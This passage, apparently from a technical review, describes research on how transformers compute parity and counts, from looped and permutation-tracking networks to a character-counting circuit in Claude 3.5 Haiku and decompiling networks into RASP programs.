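The timing of correct answers is further evidence against a running XOR that takes in one bit per loop. Wu and colleagues ran the networks for different numbers of loops and found that accuracy rose and fell in bands, which they analysed as a cycle of four loops. In one network, the most accurate loop for strings of length near 60 was $n-1$, and for longer strings it was even further below $n$. A running XOR would still have at least one bit left to read at that point, so it could only guess the parity.

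The alternating strings used in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* don't distinguish well between the two explanations. The running parities of 10101010 are 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, so an ordinary running XOR would also repeat every four steps.

Wu and colleagues then tried to correct the timing. They froze each network and trained a linear map on strings of 20 to 40 bits, applying it to every position's vector before each loop except the first. The map can't move information between positions, so it can only change what the frozen layer does next. The table gives results for longer strings. Drift is how many loops the best time to read the answer shifts per 100 bits, measured on strings of 41 to 490 bits.

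| Network | Drift without the map | Drift with the map | Accuracy without the map, 101–500 bits | Accuracy with the map, 101–500 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 0 | 0.57 later | 0.33 earlier | 35.3% | 55.7% |
| Seed 1 | 1.31 later | 1.73 later | 44.0% | 45.2% |
| Seed 2 | 0.96 earlier | 0.18 earlier | 45.1% | 73.7% |

Without the map, seed 2 drifts by two loops, or half a cycle, over about 200 bits. That could turn right answers into wrong ones, and may be why some scores are below the 50% expected from guessing. The map nearly removed this drift and raised accuracy considerably. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because seed 1's accuracy rose slightly while its drift got worse. On longer strings, of 505 to 1,000 bits, the map lowered seed 2's accuracy from 47.6% to 36.4%.

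The clearest evidence about what a single loop does comes from a different task in the same paper, where a network follows eight arrows from node to node in a graph. Although the network ran for eight loops, its intermediate outputs advanced one node per loop on some walks and two on others. Wu and colleagues trained one linear map to make the next loop advance by one node and another to make it advance by two. They copied the second layer's attention weights between the two runs and left the values unchanged, which isolates the QK part. With the two-node weights, the one-node run gave the two-node answer 65.9% of the time, up from 0.1%. The reverse swap raised one-node answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. On this task, the state entering a loop therefore affects how far the loop advances largely by changing where the heads attend.

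## Parity as a partial answer in models that track permutations

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to follow a set of objects through a long series of rearrangements. Parity rules out half of the possible outcomes. Some of the models computed parity in their early layers and worked out the rest in later layers, while others reached the answer without a separate parity step.

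### The parity of a permutation

A permutation rearranges a fixed set of objects. Any permutation can be made by swapping two objects at a time, and it is even or odd depending on the number of swaps. Different series of swaps can produce the same permutation, but their lengths are either all even or all odd. This follows from counting the pairs of objects that stand in the reverse of their original order. Swapping two neighbours changes this count by one. Swapping two distant objects amounts to an odd number of neighbour swaps, so every swap changes the count from even to odd or from odd to even.

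Bit parity belongs to a whole string, whereas each single permutation has a parity of its own. But the parities of permutations combine in the same way as bits. Doing one permutation after another joins two series of swaps, so the numbers of swaps add up. If $\epsilon(a)$ is 1 for an odd permutation and 0 for an even one, then

$$\epsilon(a_1a_2\cdots a_t)=\epsilon(a_1)\oplus\epsilon(a_2)\oplus\cdots\oplus\epsilon(a_t).$$

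Once a network has turned each permutation into a bit, finding the parity of the final arrangement is full parity on those bits.

Li and colleagues write a permutation as a row of digits that give each object's new place. With three objects, 231 moves the first object to second place, the second to third and the third to first. The single swaps 213, 132 and 321 are odd. The rotations 231 and 312 are even because each takes two swaps, and 123 is even because it changes nothing. With 1 for odd and 0 for even, the sequence 213, 231, 132, 321 corresponds to the bits 1011.

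| Step | Permutation | Bit | Order of objects | Running parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | A B C | 0 |
| 1 | 213 | 1 | B A C | 1 |
| 2 | 231 | 0 | C B A | 1 |
| 3 | 132 | 1 | C A B | 0 |
| 4 | 321 | 1 | B A C | 1 |

An odd final parity leaves three candidates: BAC, ACB and CBA. Choosing among them requires knowing the order of the steps, which does not affect parity. For example, applying 231 before 213 gives ACB after two steps instead of CBA, although both arrangements are odd.

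### Merging segments, with or without parity

Li and colleagues mostly used Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model, but also tested other sizes of Pythia and GPT-2. Their data were a million sequences, each with 100 permutations of either three or five objects. After each permutation, the model had to output the current arrangement. There are 6 possible arrangements of three objects and 120 of five.

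Li and colleagues considered four algorithms that a transformer might use and found no evidence of two of them. One applies a single permutation per layer, so 12 layers would cover only the start of a sequence. The other finds the whole answer in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence, which is possible for three objects.

Some models instead matched the associative algorithm, which merges neighbouring segments. After layer $l$, each position holds the combined effect of the last $2^l$ permutations, so seven layers are enough for 100 permutations. In the example, the first layer merges 213 and 231 into 321, and 132 and 321 into 312. The second layer merges 321 and 312 into 213, which turns ABC into BAC.

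The other models were consistent with a parity-associative algorithm. It computes the parity at every position in early layers, then finds the rest of the answer by merging segments.

Li and colleagues used activation patching to tell the two apart. They took pairs of sequences that differed only in the first permutation, ran one, and replaced its internal values at a chosen layer with the other's, at every position up to some point. In a network that merges segments, information about the first permutation moves towards the end of the sequence as the segments grow, so the copied stretch must get exponentially longer with depth to change the answer completely.

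They also trained probes, which are small linear classifiers that try to read a quantity from a network's internal values.

| Observation | Associative models | Parity-associative models |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for the arrangement | Improves roughly exponentially with depth | Same |
| Probe for parity | Fails, or succeeds only at the last layer | Succeeds from early layers |
| Patching between sequences with the same final parity | Needed stretch grows exponentially with depth | Same |
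| Patching between sequences with opposite final parities | Needed stretch grows exponentially with depth | Nearly the whole sequence needed after about layers 3 to 5 |
| Highest parity-head score, three objects | 3.3% | 90.1% |
| Highest parity-head score, five objects | 5.9% | 83.6% |
| Length at which accuracy falls below 98% | Same for parity and arrangement | Greater for parity |
| Order of learning | Parity and arrangement together | Parity first |

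The arrangement probe and same-parity patching fit both algorithms. Experiments that set internal values to zero showed that the important positions become more widely spaced in deeper layers, which also fits both. These results support merging but can't show whether a network computes parity separately.

Opposite-parity patching is the strongest evidence that some networks use parity as a partial answer. In the parity-associative models, copying the activations for part of the sequence after the early layers moved the prediction towards the right arrangement but left its parity wrong. Parity had therefore reached the final position before some of the remaining information.

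The parity-head score is the percentage of sequence lengths at which a head gives odd permutations significantly more attention than even ones. A head that counts odd permutations would need this preference, but the preference alone doesn't show that the head counts. Attention averages the values it reads, so a head that attended only to odd permutations and copied the same value from each would give the same output for any number of them. Li and colleagues' interventions replaced whole residual-stream vectors, so they don't test what the parity heads contribute.

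Li and colleagues describe all these signatures as necessary but not sufficient for the algorithms. Their account of the second algorithm is also incomplete, because it doesn't specify how the network merges the information other than parity. In the three-object models, the internal values for the six arrangements formed a triangular prism, with the even arrangements on one triangle and the odd ones on the other. The edges between the triangles paired each even arrangement with an odd one, and these pairings differed from run to run.

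### What decides which mechanism a model learns

On average, architecture and starting weights had the most effect on which mechanism a model learned, and size had little. The order of the training data alone could also change the mechanism. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the two mechanisms, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia models tended towards the associative algorithm if pretrained and towards the parity-associative one if trained from random weights. These comparisons classify models by only one of the signatures, accuracy at different lengths, measured after 10,000 training steps.

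Li and colleagues could also steer models toward the parity-associative algorithm by first teaching them to predict only the parity. This worked even with pretrained Pythia models. A network can therefore carry a parity computation over from a simpler task to a larger one. Learning the parity-associative algorithm seems to be a disadvantage, since models that learned the associative algorithm generally converged faster and did better on long sequences.

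To push models toward the associative algorithm, Li and colleagues first trained them to predict the next token in artificial documents made of permutation symbols, some of which tended to occur together. Models trained from scratch in this way always learned that algorithm afterwards. Training on documents of uniformly random symbols didn't have this effect.

Starting training with short sequences didn't favour either mechanism. Of five GPT-2 models trained on gradually longer sequences, two learned the associative mechanism and three learned the parity-associative one. All five had perfect accuracy on sequences of 25 permutations, and the difference appeared only when training moved on to 50.

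Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, partly replicated these results for three objects. Of three Pythia-160M models they trained from random weights, only one learned parity first. In a larger experiment with the same 12-layer architecture, seven of eight did, which agrees better with the original finding. For five objects, they trained much narrower networks with 4, 8 or 12 layers, 36 at each depth. Of these, 33, 28 and 31 respectively learned parity first, and none learned anything like the associative algorithm.

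### Networks that stop at parity

Zhang and Li also trained four-layer networks with about three million weights. Many of these networks never learned more than parity. The table shows their accuracy from the 17th permutation to the 100th.

| Task | Possible arrangements | Parity accuracy | Exact accuracy | Expected from parity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three objects | 6 | 99.9% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
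| Four objects | 24 | 99.8–100% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Five objects | 120 | 79–100% | 1.3–1.7% | 1.7% |
| Five objects, even permutations only | 60 | – | 1.7% | 1.7% |

The last row is a control that uses only even permutations, so parity carries no information, and the network did no better than guessing. Longer training helped a four-object network little. After five million updates, it tracked the first nine arrangements well, but beyond the 16th it still gave little more than the parity.

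These networks largely ignore the order of the permutations. When Zhang and Li shuffled the earlier permutations in each sequence, the predictions barely changed beyond the first few positions. They also prove that a network given only how often each permutation occurs can recover with certainty exactly those properties of the result that don't depend on order. For permutations of three or more objects, parity is the only such property. The networks therefore seem to have learned the same kind of counting shortcut as networks trained on bit parity.

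The partial answer can be something other than parity. If only even permutations of four objects are allowed, counting still narrows the 12 possible arrangements to a set of four. A network trained on this task predicted the right set 99.96% of the time and the right arrangement 24.98% of the time.

A model can learn to track permutations without first going through a stage where it gets only the parity right. One LSTM that learned to track five objects perfectly first tracked the location of one object, then of two, then of three.

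### Does the rest of the computation use the parity?

Parity would be a reusable component if later layers used it to work out the rest of the arrangement. A hand-built algorithm for three objects can do this. Write every permutation as a rotation by $\beta$ places, followed in the odd case by the swap 213. If $\epsilon_{t-1}$ is the running parity before step $t$, the total rotation is

$$k_t = k_{t-1}+(-1)^{\epsilon_{t-1}}\beta_t \pmod 3.$$

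Each new rotation counts forwards if the running parity is even and backwards if it is odd. In the example, the rotations are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the parities before them are even, odd, odd and even. The total is 0 − 1 − 1 + 2 = 0, and the final parity is odd, so the first two objects of ABC are swapped, giving BAC. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) combines a two-state parity tracker with a three-state rotation tracker in this way. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) sketches the same design as two recurrent layers. A transformer could use a similar method to find the whole answer in a fixed number of layers, but Li and colleagues found no evidence of this kind of algorithm.

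The parity-associative models merge segments instead, which also requires parity. If two neighbouring segments have rotations $k_1$ and $k_2$, and the first has parity $\epsilon_1$, their combined rotation is $k_1+(-1)^{\epsilon_1}k_2$, so the two rotations alone don't determine it. More generally, Zhang and Li's algebra implies that, for three objects, parity is the only informative partial summary of a segment that can be merged on its own. Merging the three pairs in the prism requires further information.

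A network could compute a segment's parity by taking the XOR of the early layers' running parities on either side of it. But it could also keep each segment's full permutation while merging, and use the early parity only to improve the final prediction. Li and colleagues' results fit both possibilities. Flipping the running parities inside a parity-associative model just after it computes them could help distinguish the two. If merging uses these values, the flip should often change the answer's rotation as well as its parity.

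Zhang and Li intervened on parity, but in four-object networks that had learned little else. They averaged the final hidden vectors for even and for odd arrangements and took the direction between the two averages. They then replaced only the final hidden vector's component along this direction with the corresponding component from a sequence of opposite parity. This changed the predicted parity in virtually every case. Replacing the rest of the vector, or the component along a random direction, almost never changed it.

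A second experiment tested whether later positions use an earlier position's value. Zhang and Li replaced the whole vector at the 51st position just before the last layer, in 40 saved networks trained on various tasks of this kind. In the median network, only 0.05% of predictions 20 positions later changed accordingly. This suggests that each position's count is computed separately instead of by updating a running parity. The test is limited because only one attention layer remained to carry the value to later positions. In some networks, the replacement also often failed to change the prediction even at the 51st position.

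There is little sign that language models use either mechanism on ordinary text. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied pretrained models that read about objects being put into boxes, moved and removed. The models gathered the relevant facts in parallel once the text named the box in question, rather than building up the state step by step across words or layers. Tang and colleagues suspect that their results differ from Li and colleagues' because each operation names the object it affects. Putting an object into a box or removing one is also not a permutation, so these tasks have no overall parity to compute. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) examines swaps described in words, but each text contains only one swap, so there is no running parity to track.

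## Counting in one-layer models and in a language model

Most transformers that compute full parity use the number of ones. Chiang and Cholak's circuit marks the position whose index equals that number, the counting shortcut looks up the number's parity, and Zhang and Li's permutation networks apparently count odd permutations. Each needs a count that later components can use, but softmax attention produces an average. Several recent papers study the counting step by itself, and one traces it through a production language model.

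### From an average to a count

Because attention weights sum to 1, a head that attends only to the ones gives the same output however many there are, and uniform attention gives only a fraction. A fixed start token makes the count recoverable. Let the start token and every 1 have a score of 0, and let every 0 have a score so low that its weight is negligible. If the string contains $c$ ones, the start token's share of the attention is

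$$a=\frac{1}{1+c}.$$

If the OV part writes 1 for the start token and nothing for the others, the head outputs 1/4 for 1011 and 1/7 for 10111011. At any length, the count is $1/a-1$, where $a$ is the head's output. The start token serves as a reference because it occurs exactly once, so its share of the attention depends on the number of ones. The parity constructions that encode $1/c$ use the same idea, with the small combined weight of the zeros as the reference.

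The count can be recovered from the start token's share of attention, but large counts give nearly equal shares. Going from zero ones to one lowers the share by 0.5, while going from 99 to 100 lowers it by about 0.0001. A later component has to magnify these small differences.

Comparing two counts is easier and needs no start token. If one kind of token raises a head's output and another lowers it by the same amount, the sign of the average shows which kind is more frequent, whatever the denominator. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) found a few counting rules in the attention heads of GPT-2 small, where an output feature switches on only when a word's count exceeds a certain value or the count of another word. Majority is a comparison of this kind, but parity depends on the exact count.

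### One hidden unit, or one per symbol

The histogram task is to count how often each token in a sequence occurs in that sequence. For A B D D B B, the answers are 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. On a bit string, the answer at any 1 is the Hamming weight. In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2025) studied the task in networks with one attention head, a feed-forward layer and no position vectors. They fixed the value matrix to the identity, so the head copies embeddings unchanged.

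Their first strategy, relation-based counting, compares tokens in pairs. Each symbol's embedding is a unit vector at right angles to the others, and the start token's embedding is the sum of them all. The QK circuit takes dot products, so a token has a score of 1 with the start token and with every copy of itself (including its own position), and 0 with everything else. If a symbol occurs $k$ times among $L$ tokens, its positions give the start token a share of

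$$a_k=\frac{e}{(k+1)\,e+(L-k)}.$$

For ten tokens, this share is 0.188 when $k=1$, 0.168 when $k=2$ and 0.152 when $k=3$. A single hidden unit is enough to measure it. The output layer has one logit for each possible count, and each logit is a linear function of the hidden unit's value. With suitable slopes, a different logit is highest in each interval of that value, so the network outputs the right count.

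Computing parity from the same attention pattern takes more hidden units, as in the counting shortcut. A parity network has only two logits, and their difference is also a straight-line function of the hidden unit while the unit is active. With one hidden unit, the answer could therefore change only once or twice as the count rises, but parity changes every time the count rises by one.

The second strategy, inventory-based counting, has a hidden unit for every symbol in the alphabet. Attention can be uniform, so each position receives the average of all the embeddings. The residual connection then adds the current token's own embedding, and every hidden unit subtracts 1. At a B in A B D D B B, the units for A, B and D receive

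$$\tfrac16-1,\qquad \tfrac36+1-1,\qquad \tfrac26-1.$$

ReLU sets the first and third units to zero, which leaves 0.5 from the unit for B. Since the length is fixed at six, 0.5 corresponds to a count of three.

The available strategy depends on the attention layer. The table gives the number of hidden units in each construction for an alphabet of 32 symbols, with embeddings of at least 32 entries.

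| Attention | Start token | Hidden units | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the tokens, with softmax | Yes | 1 | Pairwise comparison |
| Depends on the tokens, without softmax | No | 1 | Pairwise comparison |
| Depends on the tokens, with softmax | No | 32 | Inventory |
| Same weights for every input | No | 32 | Inventory |

The second and third rows differ only in the softmax. Without softmax, the total attention rises with the number of matching tokens, so the total encodes the count. Softmax fixes the total at 1, so a component shared by every token is the same in the output for every input.

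Behrens and colleagues trained networks on sequences of ten tokens from an alphabet of 32, varying the embedding size and the number of hidden units from 1 to 128. Accuracy largely matched the table. Networks with softmax and no start token came close to 100% only with enough hidden units for an inventory. When the embeddings had too few dimensions to all be at right angles, some networks counted similar symbols as matches and gave answers that were too high. Others were still nearly perfect, because answers are whole numbers, so small errors don't change them. Softmax helped by reducing the weight of partial matches.

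The learned weights partly matched the constructions. The best network with a start token and two hidden units scored 99.9%. Its attention to the start token varied with the count, as the pairwise strategy requires, but tokens attended less to copies of themselves than to other symbols, the reverse of the construction. The start token's share of attention can still encode the count, but more copies should now raise it.

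Behrens and colleagues tested what the feed-forward layer used by giving it artificial mixtures of embeddings. In the network with a start token, the predicted count followed the start token's share of the mixture and hardly depended on which other symbols were present. In two networks without a start token, the predicted count mainly followed the share of the symbol supplied by the residual connection, as inventory-based counting requires. One of these two networks had nearly uniform attention, with weights of about 0.16 on the current position and 0.09 on each of the others.

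Networks large enough for both strategies are harder to classify. The singular values of the first feed-forward matrix showed a clear set of 32 directions in networks that could only keep an inventory. The pattern was less distinct in networks that could use either strategy, and Behrens and colleagues leave open whether those networks combine the two. Even some inventory networks with perfect accuracy seemed to spread the count over several hidden units instead of using one per symbol. This evidence comes from attention maps, isolated layers and accuracy at different network sizes, so it supports the two strategies in outline more than any exact set of weights.

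### How normalization changes the cost of counting

In *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) ask how large a network's parameters must become as the highest count $L$ increases. Their model has a single attention head and no feed-forward layer or residual connection. It has to count the spaces in an input made up of spaces and letters. A boundary symbol at the end of the input supplies the query and acts as the start token. To read out the count, the model takes the dot product of the head's output with a trained vector and rounds it to the nearest integer.

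Attention without softmax can count correctly up to $L$ while the size (Euclidean norm) of every trained vector stays within a limit that doesn't depend on $L$, because every space adds the same vector to the output.

With softmax, the output for $n$ spaces lies on a straight segment between the boundary symbol's embedding and the embedding of a space. If the boundary symbol has $\gamma$ times the weight of one space, the output has moved a fraction $n/(n+\gamma)$ of the way along. Multiplying by $\gamma$ gives the estimate

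$$\hat n=\frac{\gamma n}{n+\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=100$, the estimate for 100 spaces is 50. Raising the estimate to at least 99.5 requires a $\gamma$ of about 20,000, which keeps all the counts near the start of the segment, where they are almost evenly spaced. In general, $\gamma$ must grow as $L^2$, and so must the read-out's magnification. The magnification is the product of two vectors, the embedding of a space and the read-out vector, so each only needs to grow in proportion to $L$.

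Layer normalization after attention turns the segment into an arc. It rescales every output to the same size, which cancels the softmax denominator. What remains is a vector that takes an equal step for each space, projected onto a circle. If each step is $\omega$ times the size of the boundary symbol's contribution and at right angles to it, the count appears as an angle, and the estimate becomes

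$$\hat n=\frac{n}{\sqrt{1+\omega^2n^2}}.$$

For 100 spaces and $\omega=0.001$, this is 99.5. The read-out magnifies by 1,000 instead of 20,000. Less magnification is enough on the arc because the ratio $\omega n$ is squared in the denominator. A ratio of 0.1 enlarges the denominator by only 0.5%, compared with 10% on the segment.

However, plain normalization after attention raises the cost to $L^{1.5}$, because the normalized output has a fixed size and the read-out vector must supply all the magnification. Most transformers also have a trainable gain, a vector that multiplies the normalized entries. With a gain, two vectors again share the magnification and the cost falls to $L^{0.75}$, lower than with no normalization.

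Normalizing the embeddings before attention can make counting impossible beyond a certain point. It limits the attention scores, so $\gamma$ cannot exceed $e^{2\sqrt d}$ for vectors with $d$ entries. For $d=16$ this limit is about 2,980, which is too small to count past 110, however large the read-out vector is. A trainable gain removes the limit.

Shaffy and colleagues tested three of the predictions. They trained networks with 16-entry vectors, limited every vector to size $B$, and found the highest $L$ at which the networks counted correctly on every possible input.

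| Layer normalization | Vector size needed | Predicted highest count | Highest count in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $L$ | $B$ | $B^{1.00}$ |
| After attention, no gain | $L^{1.5}$ | $B^{0.67}$ | $B^{0.68}$ |
| After attention, with gain | $L^{0.75}$ | $B^{1.33}$ | $B^{1.00}$ |
| Before attention, no gain | No size is enough beyond a limit | Fixed limit | – |
| Before attention, with gain | $L$ | $B$ | – |

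Training reproduced the first two exponents but not the third. At a limit of 100, networks with a gain counted to 2,000, while both alternatives counted to 100. At a limit of 1,000, networks with a gain counted to 10,000. The construction is guaranteed to reach 20,000 at that limit, so better weights exist and the optimizer evidently did not find them.

These runs used L-BFGS, an optimizer that estimates the curvature of the loss. Adam did worse on the network without normalization. After 20 million updates, only one of six networks counted correctly on every input of up to 250 characters. For inputs of up to 500 characters, none of six did so even after 100 million updates. Their vectors grew large enough early on, but $\gamma$ increased slowly, so networks that could count in principle still gave slightly wrong counts for some inputs, and a count that is off by even one would give the wrong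 parity.

A read-out with a separate output vector for each count, like the one in the histogram networks, avoids the growth in vector size. It only has to preserve the order of the counts, so uneven spacing does not matter. However, in trained networks of this kind, the smallest margin by which the correct count led fell from about 0.001 at $L=100$ to 0.000001 at $L=1{,}000$, and only one of three runs at $L=1{,}000$ got every input right.

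Shaffy and colleagues suggest that this could explain some failures on longer inputs. If training stops with vectors just large enough to count to $L$, no arrangement of vectors of that size can count to a sufficiently large multiple of $L$. A different explanation is that the network has learned a shortcut that works only at the trained lengths. Their explanation is still a hypothesis for larger models, since the theorems cover one head with fixed query, key and value matrices.

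### A character counter in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Language models have a reason to count characters, because much of their training text has lines of limited width and predicting where a line breaks requires knowing how full it is. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an earlier production model from Anthropic, does this. In one prompt, the lines hold up to 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten more characters with its space and full stop, so the model predicts a line break. When the next word is "tin", which fits, the model predicts the word.

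The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to add up token lengths. Attention heads in the first two layers affect the count about four times as much as the feed-forward layers do. Each important first-layer head attends to the previous line break for $s$ tokens, and then increasingly to the tokens after it, up to a maximum of $r$ tokens. Tokens average about four characters, so when the head attends fully to the line break, its OV circuit writes an estimate of about $4s$ characters. When it no longer attends to the line break at all, the estimate is about $4(s+r)$. For a head with $s=4$ and $r=8$, these estimates would be 16 and 48 characters. The OV circuit also corrects the estimate if the tokens it reads are unusually long or short.

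A head like this distinguishes counts well only over part of the line, so other heads with different offsets cover the rest, and their outputs add up in the residual stream. The summed outputs of five first-layer heads predicted the character count with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.93. Using eleven heads from the first two layers raised the $R^2$ to 0.97. The second-layer heads work similarly but start from the first layer's estimate. In the small counting transformers of Zsámboki and colleagues, by contrast, the heads all solved the same subtask.

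Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve, which they call a manifold, rather than a straight line. Six dimensions held 95% of the variation among the averages. Each first-layer head writes nearly along a single direction, so the curve appears only when the heads' outputs are added. The curve reduces the crowding that Shaffy and colleagues describe. On a straight line, 150 separate counts would require either very large vectors or very small gaps, whereas a curve can keep neighbouring counts apart with vectors of about the same size.

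Another group of heads compares the count with the line width. The residual stream at a line break stores the width of the line it ended, in a form similar to the character count. The QK circuit of a boundary head rotates the count and width curves to align each count with a slightly larger width, so the head attends strongly to the line break as the current line fills up. The cosine similarity between count and width directions is at most about 0.25 before the rotation and nearly 1 for matching pairs after it. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

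One boundary head's output is about the same with 5 characters left on the line as with 17, so a single head isn't enough to determine the remaining space. Other boundary heads respond at different distances, and the sum of three heads' outputs distinguishes all the possible values. The model then combines the remaining space with the length of the likely next word. At a late layer, these two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

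To test this account, Gurnee and colleagues set the dimensions that hold the character count to zero in one early layer, and compared the result with removing equally many random dimensions. Only the first ablation had a large effect, and only where the next token was a line break. They also replaced the average vector for a count of 42 with those for other counts, within the six dimensions alone, which changed whether the model broke the line. Interventions on the remaining space had similar effects. These experiments show that the model uses the combined count, but they don't measure what each head contributes to it.

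In records of changes to computer code, some counting heads attend to the marker "@@" instead of the previous line break. This suggested that the marker might also draw the heads' attention in other text. Inserting it into the aluminum prompt did so, and disrupted the prediction of a line break, which had a probability of 0.79 before the insertion. Most of the 180 two-character insertions tested had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive were largely symbols from code, and many of these also drew attention away from the line break.

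Several devices from the small models also appear in the language model. The line break is a natural start token, which the heads use as a reference but don't count. The boundary heads resemble the lookup method of Yang and colleagues, in which the score between two encoded numbers is highest when they match, but in the boundary heads it is highest when the numbers differ by some offset. As in the two-head XOR circuits, the answer depends on a sum, and no single part of the sum determines it.

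Unlike the one-layer models, the language model does not represent its count exactly. Probes for the character count had a typical error of 5 characters, which matters little for deciding whether a long word fits but leaves the parity of the count almost completely undetermined. A high $R^2$ can hide an error of this size. A linear probe on the same counts had an $R^2$ of 0.985, which also corresponds to a typical error of about 5 if counts from 1 to 150 are equally common. The language model also lacks the single straight segment found in the one-layer models.

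Crowding appears in another language model, probably for a different reason. Shaffy and colleagues found that in the last layer of Qwen3-4B, the average vectors for neighbouring counts were less than half as far apart between 91 and 100 as between 1 and 10. Their prompts always contained 256 items and differed only in how many were the target. In the one-layer model without normalization, counts at a fixed total length are evenly spaced if both symbols have the same score, so the segment formula doesn't predict this crowding.

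### Correct counts and wrong answers

The line-break model uses its count, but other language models give wrong answers to explicit counting questions even when a probe can read the right count from their internal values. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small chat models how often "apple" occurs in a list that repeats it ten times. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, and two larger Qwen models answered correctly.

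In Llama-3.2-1B, a linear probe predicted the count with an $R^2$ above 0.99 from the first layer onwards. Venkatesh then used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to intermediate vectors, to see which number scored highest at each stage. A feed-forward layer near the end changed the top-scoring number from 12 to 8. Venkatesh concludes that the model has the right count and that this layer overwrites it.

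The ablations support only part of that conclusion. Zeroing the layer's output never corrected an answer in this model. The answer for ten words stayed at 8, and the answers for 12 and 15 words changed from 8 to 16. Before the layer, the top-ranked number was 12 for every list of 8 to 15 words, so the layer wasn't replacing a correct answer the model was about to give. Mean ablation of a late layer worked better in Llama-3.2-3B, which then answered correctly for lists of 8, 9 and 11 words, but not for 10, 12 or 15.

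The probe result may also reflect the prompt's length or the position of its last token, rather than the count. Venkatesh trained and tested the probe on 13 prompts, with 3 to 15 repetitions of a word, and more repetitions always meant a longer prompt. The Qwen3-4B prompts of constant length avoid this problem. On those, a probe gave the exact count for 66.6% of new prompts, but the two results can't be compared directly because the Qwen3-4B counts went up to 256.

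In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven chat models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. The models made different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B usually answered too low, while several Qwen models and Gemma 2 27B often gave a nearby even number for a list of odd length. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-32B was right on every list of ten items but on only 5% of lists of eleven. A preference for particular answers, such as 12 and 14, could cause these even-number errors, so they aren't evidence that the models compute parity.

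When a model was wrong, a probe still recovered the true count in 85% to 96% of cases, compared with about 7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. Probes trained to predict the model's own wrong answer did worse, at 40% to 76%. But the probe for the true count failed on counts outside its training range. Longer lists also make longer prompts here, so a signal for prompt length could account for at least part of the probe's success.

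Ait Hou and colleagues also tested whether the same fix works across models that make the same kind of error. Multiplying the output of a late feed-forward layer by −0.5 corrected 20% and 25% of the errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B. Even in Qwen2.5-32B, applying the change to all lists corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct answers wrong.

A third explanation is that the model represents the count, but its digit logits barely respond to it. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, compared the direction from which a probe reads the count in Qwen3-8B with the unembedding vectors for the digits. Their average cosine similarity was 0.016, no higher than for random directions. High-dimensional vectors are usually almost perpendicular, but a probe for the model's own predicted next token had a similarity of 0.115, so some alignment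 is possible.

Retraining the unembedding's vectors for the digits 1 to 9 raised accuracy from 13.7% to 60.7% when the answer had to be one of those digits. In free generation, where the model could write any token, accuracy was 0%. Training small changes to the query and value matrices instead gave 83.1% in free generation, which suggests that the failure is partly in how attention carries the count to the answer. Garcia reports that the unmodified model's free-generation accuracy ranged from 0.1% to 38.8%, depending on the prompt format and how much text the model could write.

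A successful probe shows that some internal value varies with the count across the probe's test prompts. It doesn't show that the value represents the count rather than a correlate such as length, or that later components use it. Gurnee and colleagues found much stronger evidence when they replaced one count with another and the model's behaviour changed to fit the new count. The same kind of test is unusually sharp for parity, because raising an internal count by one should reverse the network's answer, while raising it by two should leave the answer unchanged.

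## Turning trained networks into readable programs

In most of the work described so far, a researcher guessed what a network was doing and then tested the guess. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) automated much of this process in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. Their method rewrites a trained transformer as a program and deletes the lines that hardly affect its answers. For several counting tasks, only three or four lines remained. The method failed for parity, and it is not obvious whether the cause lies in the network or the method.

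### A programming language for transformers

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP in 2021 as a language whose instructions match what a transformer's layers can do. Some instructions apply one function separately at every position, as a feed-forward layer does. Others imitate attention by having each position select the positions that pass some test, such as holding a larger number, and average their values. A program has no loops or branches, so the same few lines apply to inputs of any length.

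*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* used RASP to predict when trained transformers will generalize to longer inputs. The paper conjectures that they tend to generalize if a short RASP program solves the task at every length and the training data rule out shorter programs that work only at the trained lengths. In one task, the network receives two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and must write 2, 3, 4, 5. Networks trained on lengths up to 60 were nearly perfect on lengths up to 150. The paper calls its conjecture "phenomenological", meaning that it predicts behaviour without implying that the weights resemble the program.

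Parity has no known program in RASP-L, the restricted dialect behind these predictions, though *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* gives one that repeats its steps more times for longer inputs. Parity provably has no program in C-RASP, another dialect, whose programs count the positions that meet a condition and compare weighted sums of those counts. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) calls C-RASP the standard formalism for this kind of transformer, because length generalization is guaranteed for tasks that C-RASP can express, at least for an idealized learner.

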